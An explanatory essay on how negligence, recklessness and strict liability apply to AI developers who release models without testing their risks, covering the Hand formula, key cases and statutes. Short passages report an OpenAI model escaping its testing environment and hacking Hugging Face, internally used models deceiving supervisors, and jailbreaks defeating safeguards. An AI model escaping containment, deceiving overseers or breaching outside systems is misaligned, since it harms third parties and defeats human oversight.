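# Recklessness, negligence and blame when organisations release powerful AI systems without examining their risks

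## Fault, blame and liability: the basic ideas

Culpability is the degree to which an agent deserves blame for what it did. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long debated the culpability of drivers, doctors and manufacturers who expose other people to danger. The same problem arises for developers, the organisations that train artificial intelligence (AI) models and decide whether to release them. A developer often cannot tell what a powerful model can do until someone tests it, and the developer decides how much testing to do. If it tests little and the model then does great harm, its managers may be able to say truthfully that they did not know it could. The central difficulty is deciding whether that ignorance excuses them or is itself something to blame them for.

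When a company releases an AI system without examining its risks, three separate questions arise. The first is whether the company was wrong to release the system when it did. The second is how much blame it deserves, given what its people knew, suspected or could easily have learned. The third is what the law may do about it, which is a question of liability. Liability is a legal duty to pay, to stop or to undergo punishment.

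The answers can differ. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial has done something she ought not to have done, but no sensible person would blame her. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence, because risky conduct gives rise to a claim only once it has injured someone, however reprehensible it was. If he had hit a pedestrian, he might owe a large sum in damages. His state of mind and the risk he took would have been the same, so on most views he is about equally to blame in both cases. Some philosophers disagree and hold that outcomes do affect blame, a dispute known as moral luck. A developer that releases a dangerous model which happens to injure nobody is in the same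 position as the driver who hits nobody.

Liability can also arise without blame. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would refuse to apply such a rule, and it is hard to see what the developer did wrong.

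### Four states of mind

Much of the disagreement about blame is disagreement about states of mind, and criminal lawyers have the most exact vocabulary for these. They call the state of mind that an offence requires its mental element, or *mens rea*. The best-known American list comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, completed in 1962. It has four entries, from the most blameworthy to the least:

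- Purpose: the person's aim is to bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk, and fails to perceive it.

The drafters wanted legislatures to use these four terms in place of older ones such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The template has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. New Hampshire's legislature enacted it in the state's *General Requirements of Culpability*, and England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the template's influence. Congress has never adopted it, so federal crimes still use a mixture of older terms.

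Two of the Code's rules are especially relevant to AI companies. First, proof of a more culpable state of mind than the offence requires is always enough, so a prosecutor who has to show recklessness can do so by showing knowledge or purpose. Second, if a statute doesn't specify a mental element, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. For many offences, then, negligence is not a crime but recklessness is, and the difference between them is whether the defendant was aware of the risk. A company that never looked for a danger may never have become aware of it, and if only awareness counts, that company is better off than a rival that looked, found something worrying and went ahead. Some offences have no mental element, but the Code limits these to minor violations and to statutes outside the Code where the legislature plainly intended strict liability.

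"Negligence" has two meanings. In civil law it is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. Criminal negligence under the Code is harder to prove, because the failure to notice the risk must be a "gross deviation" from that care. A developer could therefore lose a civil suit for negligence without having been criminally negligent.

### Civil and criminal cases

The same release can lead to a civil case, a criminal case, both or neither. The U.S. Courts' public guides *Civil Cases* and *Criminal Cases* describe the main features of each type of case.

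| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Usually the person or organisation that suffered the harm; sometimes a public authority | Only the government |
| Standard of proof | Usually a "preponderance of the evidence": more likely than not | "Beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Outcome if the defendant loses | Money for the plaintiff, or an order to stop the harmful conduct | Prison, a fine to the government, or restitution to victims |

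Civil courts also use a standard between the two in the table. For certain claims, such as fraud, the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing evidence", which means that the claim must be highly probable, according to EBSCO's *Standards of proof*. Civil awards can also include punitive damages, money beyond compensation that is meant to punish and deter, so blame can affect the size of a civil award as well as criminal punishment.

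The civil and criminal standards of proof differ greatly in practice. If a jury thinks it 60% likely that a company failed to take reasonable care, an injured plaintiff who has proved the rest of the claim will win. That level of certainty would not be enough for a prosecutor, who would also have to prove the particular mental element in the statute. A court can fine a company but cannot imprison it.

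Many disputes end before anyone decides who was at fault. More than 90% of federal criminal defendants plead guilty, according to U.S. Courts, and civil litigants often settle. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early chatbot case over alleged harm to a teenager, the trial court refused to dismiss the suit. Ramakrishnan records the news in January 2026 that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related suits, so no jury decided whether either company had been careless.

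There is little case law on AI developers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has predicted that laboratories would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities for damage done by their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed...*, a report on unease among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was speaking as a businessman, and arguing that fears about AI are a distraction and no reason to regulate. Ramakrishnan is more cautious. He thinks ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (civil liability for injuring others) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Developers might also face the special rules for defective products, some of which are strict, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. If he is right, a person injured by an AI system will usually have to show that someone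 at the developer was at fault.

### How a model reaches the public

Seeing where that fault might lie requires a rough understanding of how developers make and release a model. Ramakrishnan describes this process more fully than most lawyers do.

Training starts with a very large set of more or less random numbers, called weights. An algorithm feeds the model part of a text, compares its guess at the next word with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess will be slightly better. After many rounds, the model predicts text well but can do nothing else. Developers then add abilities by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for solving problems in mathematics and programming, and connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. No engineer writes down what the finished model will do, as a programmer does for ordinary software. Even the people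 who produced the weights largely can't interpret them, so they mostly have to find out what the model does by trying it.

Developers test for risks by running evaluations that measure what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and how readily it does harmful things, such as encourage a suicidal user. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them could give such help. These tests miss dangers for several reasons. The developer may leave a danger out of the test plan. Most published evaluation work has dealt with catastrophic risks like cyberattacks and biological weapons, and commitments to serious testing for child safety and mental health came later. The developer may also test an early version and then add abilities to it. Testers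 may fail to draw out an ability the model already has, because a little extra training or software can greatly improve a model's performance, and people sometimes discover the best way to do this only after release. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Developers try to limit the dangers they find with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use and asking some users to prove who they are. Users try to get round these with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make the safeguards fail. Ramakrishnan cites a report of December 2025 in which the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. When a developer leaves something unexamined, it is often the safeguards. The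 developer may know precisely what its model could do without them but have only a vague idea of how well they work, especially in long conversations, where they can weaken. Developers also need to check the security of the model's weights, since a thief who copies them can remove the safeguards.

Before releasing a model, or instead of releasing it, a developer can use it inside the company, above all for AI research. A model used only internally can still deceive its supervisors or reach systems outside the company, and there are no customers to complain and few outsiders who could notice. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays the Axios report.

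Releasing a system means making it available to others, and the form of release affects how much a developer can do about a fault it discovers late. With closed release, people use the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights, so it can continue to monitor and investigate the model, correct it or cut off access. With open release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download and can never take them back, so it may be able to do little about a serious fault except warn people. There are also intermediate arrangements. Anthropic, for instance, gave one powerful model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

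### Risks nobody could find, risks nobody looked for, and risks people suspected

When an unexamined risk turns into harm, it matters a good deal why nobody had examined it.

Sometimes nobody could have found a risk before release. For example, users might discover a year later how to draw out a dangerous ability that no technique available at release would have revealed. Choi observes that a reasonable AI modeller need not use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice, so it is difficult to fault the developer for missing the ability. However, when developers say that no one can predict how their models behave, Choi answers that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for what it does, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact course of events was not.

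In other cases, a competent search would have found the risk, but nobody made one. Negligence ordinarily covers these cases, and it does not require that anyone at the company suspected the risk at all. As Choi says, ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, because everyone who builds AI models has to know what a reasonably prudent builder would know.

Finally, someone may have suspected the risk, but the company did not pursue it. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation that appeared in The Straits Times, describes a possible case. The reporters write that two employees warned top executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environments. The executives reportedly told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released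 on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report to it. No court has tested this journalistic account, and how much blame it would support depends partly on how closely the warnings matched what later went wrong.

A warning sign must give a developer reason to suspect a specific danger. It could be a test result, incident, complaint or staff report. Knowing that a model has undiscovered flaws is not enough, because every developer knows this about its models. If that counted as suspecting a risk, every release would involve ignoring a suspicion, and the idea would not help distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

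### A worked example

The facts are contested in most real disputes, so a simple case with invented numbers is useful for comparing standards of fault.

A company is preparing to release a new AI model when two warning signs lead staff to put the chance that it has a serious fault at 10%. If it has the fault, releasing it will cause $1 billion of harm. The company could do a further study for $20 million, including the cost of the delay. The study would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and would not report a fault if there is none. The company releases the model without doing the study.

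## Negligence: how much care a developer owes

Suppose the model in the worked example has the fault and causes the $1 billion of harm, and the victims sue the company for negligence. They must prove five things, which lawyers call the elements of the claim: that the company owed them a duty of care; that it breached that duty; that the breach was a factual cause of their injury; that it was also a proximate cause, meaning the connection was not too remote; and that they suffered a kind of harm for which courts award damages.

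As Choi explains, modern courts treat the duty of care as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and in most cases nobody disputes it. The exceptions often depend on the kind of harm. American courts readily compensate people for bodily injury and damaged property, but they recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress. Both victims seem to him to have a clear claim to a remedy, but under existing rules neither could recover from the developer. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

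Factual cause is harder to prove. The victims must show that they would have escaped injury if the company had taken the care it failed to take. In the worked example they probably can, because the study had an 80% chance of finding the fault. If the chance were only 40%, they would not meet the "more likely than not" standard, even if every careful company would have done the study. Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks the opacity of AI models will make factual cause a serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement once a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not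 try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for over five hours. The appeals court awarded full damages, even though a search might well have been hopeless.

Proximate cause depends largely on what the developer could foresee. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the modern trend is to excuse a defendant for a third party's misuse of its product only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies and researchers have warned so publicly about misuse that a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Choi thinks a developer has a better argument when somebody else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

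Breach is probably the hardest element of negligence to prove in AI cases, partly because proving it makes factual cause easier to prove. Nobody has settled what a careful developer does. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit filed in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google launched its own. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Even if the two sides agreed on how long the testing took, they would still need a way to decide whether that was long enough.

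### The Hand formula

The best-known method comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

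B < P × L

Many precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The cost of such a precaution should be compared with how much it reduces the expected harm.

In the worked example, the expected harm without the study is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. The study would have an 80% chance of finding the fault if it exists. If the company then repaired the fault or cancelled the release, the expected harm would fall to $20 million. The study would therefore reduce expected harm by $80 million at a cost of $20 million, so by Hand's test the company was negligent to skip it.

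The margin is wide. If p is the probability of a fault, the study is worth doing whenever

p × 0.8 × $1 billion > $20 million

which is true whenever p is above 2.5%. The company might object that finding the fault would have been expensive too, because it would have had to repair it. But the study had only an 8% chance of finding a fault (10% × 80%), and it would still have been worth doing unless the repair cost more than $750 million.

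The formula also limits how much testing a company must do. If the study finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fault drops from 10% to about 2.2%. A second study, equally good and independent of the first, would save about $17 million and cost $20 million. A company that stopped after one clean study would not be negligent, even if the model turned out to have the fault.

Hand's test depends on the risk a reasonable developer would have seen in the two warning signs, so managers who never read the reports are held to the same standard as managers who read and dismissed them.

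A company can also be careless by Hand's test and still win in court. Suppose a study has only a 40% chance of finding the fault but would save $40 million on average, twice its cost. The company should do the study. If it doesn't, the victims cannot show that the study would probably have saved them, so they recover nothing unless the court relaxes the rule on factual cause.

### When nobody can defend a probability

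In a real case, one expert might put the chance of a fault at 1% and another at 20%, with little to support either figure. At 1% the study saves $8 million and isn't worth doing, but at 20% it saves $160 million and the company was obviously careless.

Hand's test is still some use here, because the parties only have to agree on whether the probability is above 2.5%. This threshold falls as the possible harm grows. If the fault could cause $100 billion of harm, the study would be worth doing at a probability of one in 4,000. However, experts are even less able to tell one in 4,000 from one in 40,000 than 1% from 20%. With stakes that high, a plaintiff's lawyer could justify almost any further test by pointing to a tiny chance of disaster.

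Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists the factors that courts weigh as the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the harm and the burden of safeguards, which are Hand's three terms without the numbers. The article also expresses doubt that judges without technical expertise should decide such things while the technology is so poorly understood. Courts have had this difficulty with every new technology, and they have mostly dealt with it by looking at what others in the same business do.

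Custom is useful evidence of which precautions are practical and affordable, but an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case from 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges and cargo in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather reports on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand, who also wrote that opinion, held the owners liable anyway, since a whole trade may be slow to adopt a precaution it plainly needs. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the result as a comparison between the cost of a radio and the value of the lost cargo. On this approach, a developer that shows its competitors also skipped a test has some evidence in its favour, but not a complete defence.

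Doctors and lawyers get more protection, because courts generally judge them by the established customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a respectable minority school has taken enough care even if most doctors disagree. Choi thinks a similar rule may suit AI developers, because their methods are changing fast and there may be no single reasonable way to build a model. He adds that experts would have to describe the industry's customs under oath, and that developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices. But only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, and they are racing one another. If custom determines how much care they owe, a few of them can lower the standard for all by skipping the same precaution, which is the danger Hand was guarding against in *The T.J. Hooper*.

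Expertise also raises the standard of care. A court would compare a developer's staff with competent people in the same job. Choi suggests that an AI modeller might have to show the skill of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, while a person who cleans training data would not. American courts take into account a defendant's special knowledge as well. A laboratory that has discovered a better way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities can't excuse itself by saying that an ordinary laboratory would not have known the method.

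Published standards can give a jury something more definite. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and usually regard compliance with regulations as necessary but not enough. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may already have some legal force. This is true only where the document is specific. Choi points out that the NIST framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment, and that NIST admits experts disagree on how to measure the risks. A jury could not use the framework to decide whether one week of testing was enough.

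Developers' own safety frameworks are often more specific, and California and New York have passed statutes requiring large developers to disclose their protocols for catastrophic risks. If the company in the worked example had publicly promised to do a further study whenever two warning signs pointed to the same fault, the victims would hardly need the 10% figure. American courts generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as the legal standard, because making them the standard would give careful companies a reason to promise less.

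### Negligence or strict liability

There would be no need to define reasonable care if developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. The law already imposes this kind of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite.

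Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the most advanced AI systems in the same way. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that developers take too many risks when other people suffer the harm. Negligence law only partly corrects this, because the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and Weil thinks courts will not count "don't build it" as a precaution. He would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance for dangers too large for any company to pay for. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, with changes such as making it easier to prove breach when a model behaves outrageously. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for models with thousands of uses, and that it also covers theft of a model's weights and harm from internal use, which the special rules for defective products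 would not cover.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most directly about risks that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence "has no purchase" on these risks because there is no reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark, in an English case about a stray cricket ball, that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous model because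 it could not make the model any safer. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger when a developer knows that a serious risk remains. He is less clearly right about how judges will behave, because they sometimes rule that merely making a product cannot be negligent, and no court has yet decided the point for an AI model. Weil's rule also covers cases that negligence does not. Suppose the company in the worked example does the study, finds nothing and releases the model, with about $22 million of expected harm remaining. Under negligence, the victims bear this loss, so the company has no financial reason to consider it. Strict liability makes the company bear the loss, so it will release the model only if the release is worth more than $22 million to it.

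This is an advantage only if the company also receives most of the benefits of the release. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Many people benefit from the answers and pay little for them, while a few might use them to harm themselves. A developer who has to pay for every such injury, but collects only a small part of the benefit, has a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was unreasonable to give the answer. Ramakrishnan also quotes Weil's reply that the government should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. But a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for suppressing that particular answer. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would do that, and no legislature is likely to create one. This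 seems a decisive objection to strict liability for everyday uses, but a much weaker one for an ability such as designing new pathogens, which few members of the public have any use for.

Neither rule works well when the harm is greater than everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose between three levels of safety. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

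| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected liability for the company under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Society would be best off with comprehensive safety, but under strict liability the company does best with basic safety, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives it a better incentive, since a company that takes enough care might avoid liability altogether. This is true if a jury would accept advanced safety as reasonable. The company would then choose advanced safety, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is better than an expected cost of $60 million with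 basic safety. But if the jury would require comprehensive safety, which is the standard Hand's formula gives on these figures, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so a company that cared only about money would choose basic safety and accept that it was being negligent.

Weil proposes punitive damages to address this problem. No court can make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe, so he would have courts charge the company in advance, when it causes a smaller accident of a related kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weakness is expected to cause one $500 billion catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents costing $5 million each. A court would add $500 million to the damages for each small accident. Weil admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this would be a large change, because American courts award punitive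 damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen. He also concedes that the method fails if small accidents don't come first, and that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. His compulsory insurance proposal seems more promising because it depends less on small accidents, since an insurer would have to decide before training or release whether the risk was acceptable. But it could cover only what insurers can pay. Kierans and colleagues describe how Congress dealt with the same difficulty for nuclear power in 1957 by capping the industry's liability at the insurance available. The cap secured quick payment for victims but did not limit the size of a possible accident.

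The case for strict liability is weakest when someone else misuses a developer's model. Suppose a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and it misdiagnoses a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Courts have generally refused to treat selling a dangerous thing, such as a gun, as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses it. A narrower rule might cover only models with exceptionally dangerous abilities, but these are hard to define. An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders, and whether releasing it is justified depends on how much it helps each, which a negligence case would examine anyway. Negligence can also cover some misuse that the developer never intended. In 2008, Florida's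 Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. State courts may still disagree about how far this duty extends to AI, as they have about gun makers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would combine the two approaches. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the bill in July 2026 for legislatures to adopt. Developers would be strictly liable only for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm.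 Start-ups, universities and ordinary users would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. Below the thresholds, victims could still sue for negligence.

A bill this narrow avoids most of the objection about medical advice and other everyday uses. It also spares the victims of a catastrophe from having to prove what happened inside a laboratory. But it applies strict liability in the cases where the developer is most likely to go bankrupt, and the institute's summary does not include the compulsory insurance that Weil recommends. The thresholds are also abrupt. If the fault in the worked example destroyed $1 billion of property, the developer of a large enough model would have to pay however careful it had been, but at $900 million the victims would have to prove negligence. For models whose weights anyone can download, the developer would be liable for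 five years, but only for catastrophes that were "reasonably foreseeable", so the parties would still have to argue about foreseeability, one of the main ideas in negligence.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different AI harms, which seems right given the arguments above. Negligence is the better general rule, but there is a good case for strict liability with compulsory insurance for a small class of extreme dangers. For the very largest harms, neither rule can replace supervision before release, as Ramakrishnan also concludes.

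### What strict liability leaves out

Two companies release models with the same fault, and each causes $1 billion of harm. One did the $20 million study, but unluckily it missed the fault. The other ignored the warning signs and did nothing. Under strict liability, both owe the same compensation, and the court doesn't need to find out which company did the study.

Choi objects to strict liability because he thinks that, like most other proposals for governing AI, it directs attention to the system and away from the people who designed and tested it, and so lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they do. Victims learn from a finding of negligence that somebody should have acted differently, and other developers learn what they should do. To prove negligence, the victims' lawyers have to investigate how the company made its decisions, and what they discover can damage its reputation.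 Some of this would still happen under strict liability, because plaintiffs who want punitive damages would have to prove that the company behaved badly. But no one would have to examine the company's conduct to reach an ordinary settlement for compensation.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that strict liability does express a moral judgment. It holds that people owe one another a kind of care that only a person can give, and that a company that hands this work to a machine has failed them even if its decision was reasonable. This might be plausible for a chatbot that replaces a counsellor, but it doesn't apply to a model that someone uses to break into a power station. It would also treat careful and careless companies as having failed in the same way.

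### Blame for what one did not notice

Choi's objection assumes that a negligent company deserves blame. Some philosophers of criminal law deny this when the people involved were unaware of the risk. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that people are culpable when they choose, without a good enough reason, to impose a risk they know about. Someone who never notices a risk makes no such choice. In one of their examples, a couple start running their child's bath, go to greet their dinner guests and forget the bath, and the child drowns. When the parents should have gone back upstairs, nothing in their minds prompted them to, and people can't simply decide to remember something. The parents may still be culpable if they realised when they left the bathroom that they might forget, but then they are to blame for recklessly choosing to leave.

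Alexander and Ferzan also attack the idea of the reasonable person. If the reasonable person had all the beliefs and habits of the person who forgot, he would have forgotten too. If he knew everything, he would never make a mistake. The law has to imagine somebody in between, and Alexander and Ferzan see no principled way to decide which facts he should know.

H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, had given the main reply to this kind of scepticism in a 1961 essay, *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility*. He thought it was a mistake to assume that people control only what they are thinking about at the time. A workman who throws slates off a roof into a busy street without looking can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't think, because he had the ability and every opportunity to do so. Hart would therefore ask whether the person failed to take precautions that any reasonable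 person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this person, with his own capacities, could have taken them. If so, he had a fair chance to avoid doing harm, and it is fair to blame him.

A sceptic can answer that having a general capacity is different from being able to use it when it is needed. The workman can usually think about passers-by, but something has to make him think about them now. This is a difficulty for sudden lapses like the forgotten bath, but a much smaller one for the release of an AI model, which takes months and involves many people whose job is to look for dangers. A company can schedule a review, write a list of things to test and assign someone to read the complaints, so it does not have to rely on a thought occurring to someone at the right moment.

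Hart's second question also explains why someone who loses a negligence case doesn't always deserve blame. Civil courts judge a beginner by the same standard as everybody else, so an amateur who releases a model may have to pay damages for failing to take care that was beyond his abilities. A large laboratory can seldom claim that the necessary care was beyond its abilities. If it had the experts, money and time to find a fault, and nobody there thought to look, on Hart's view it had a fair opportunity to avoid the harm and deserves some blame for not using it. Alexander and Ferzan would ask whether anyone had realised earlier that the testing might be inadequate.

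## The duty to investigate: when warning signs require a closer look

Unlike the parents who forgot the bath and had nothing to remind them, the company in the worked example has two warning signs, so its managers can hardly claim they never thought of the danger. Those signs give the company a duty to investigate, which is an obligation to find out more about a risk before or while exposing others to it. Plaintiffs seldom sue for breach of this duty by name. Judges usually treat it as part of the duty of care and ask whether a reasonable company would have investigated.

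What the duty requires in a particular case depends on what triggers it, how far it extends, when the company has done enough and whom it protects. These in turn depend on the stage at which the company should have been investigating.

| Stage | What triggers the duty | How far it reaches | When the company has done enough | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The plan to release a model that could foreseeably hurt people | Every serious danger a competent developer would think of | When more testing would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent | Users, and anyone else the model could foreseeably hurt |
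| Following up a warning sign | The sign itself, if it points to a specific danger | That danger and its likely causes | When the company has confirmed the danger and dealt with it, or has good grounds to dismiss it | The people the warning concerns, sometimes one named person |
| Monitoring after release | Continued use of the model | Whatever the company can observe at reasonable cost | Only when people stop using the model | The same people as testing before release |

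A warning sign can turn an optional study into a required one. If staff in the worked example had put the chance of the fault at 1% before the two signs appeared, the company could have skipped the study under Hand's test, but it would have had to do the study once the signs raised the chance to 10%.

A warning sign also helps the company know where to look. Before release, staff have to think of the dangers themselves and may miss one in good faith. Once a customer complains that the model encourages delusions, staff know what to test for. But a large developer receives many complaints, most of them trivial or mistaken, and can't commission a major study of each. It can reasonably start with a quick check and investigate further only if the check doesn't dispel the suspicion.

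### What courts have required of manufacturers

Courts worked out most of these rules in cases about physical products. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos for more than thirty years and developed two fatal diseases from the dust. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld his award against the manufacturers. Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, which includes keeping up with scientific discoveries. It must also test its products, and do more research when the danger is greater. The asbestos companies had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them, or checked how much dust those workers breathed.

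This rule prevents a manufacturer from benefiting from its own ignorance. A court treats the manufacturer as having known everything an expert would have known and everything reasonable testing would have shown. But in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, the highest court of Massachusetts said that a manufacturer need not warn of a risk that was unforeseeable at the time of sale and that no reasonable testing could have revealed.

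Some courts also refuse to treat a failure to test as a wrong in itself. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), another case about implants, a California appeals court rejected a separate claim for failure to do long-term tests. It reasoned that nobody could say the lack of tests had injured the plaintiff without knowing what they would have found. The plaintiff has to show that testing would have led the manufacturer to change the design or issue a warning. Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California, so this decision could greatly affect them.

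A manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a seller should issue a later warning if a reasonable seller would. This depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify and reach the people in danger, whether they are likely to be unaware of the risk, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. But the commentary says that constant monitoring of products in use is usually too burdensome to require, though courts do expect makers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring their products.

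That reasoning doesn't fit a closed AI model very well. A company that makes ladders doesn't know what happens to them after they are sold, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers handles every conversation and can search them automatically for signs of trouble. The main drawback of monitoring is that it intrudes on users' privacy. But a developer that already scans conversations to enforce its own rules can't easily claim that looking for warning signs is impractical. If the developer releases the model openly, it can't see users' conversations and is much more like the ladder company.

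### What statutes require

A negligence suit can begin only after someone has suffered harm. Legislatures can require companies to look for dangers earlier, but most new AI statutes mainly require companies to disclose what they have chosen to do.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring developers to investigate risks. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers of older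 models have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories' promises include monitoring models after release and revising their assessment if they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. That is close to a duty triggered by a warning sign. The Code leaves other matters, such as the choice of risk tiers, to the developer. Under a measure quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

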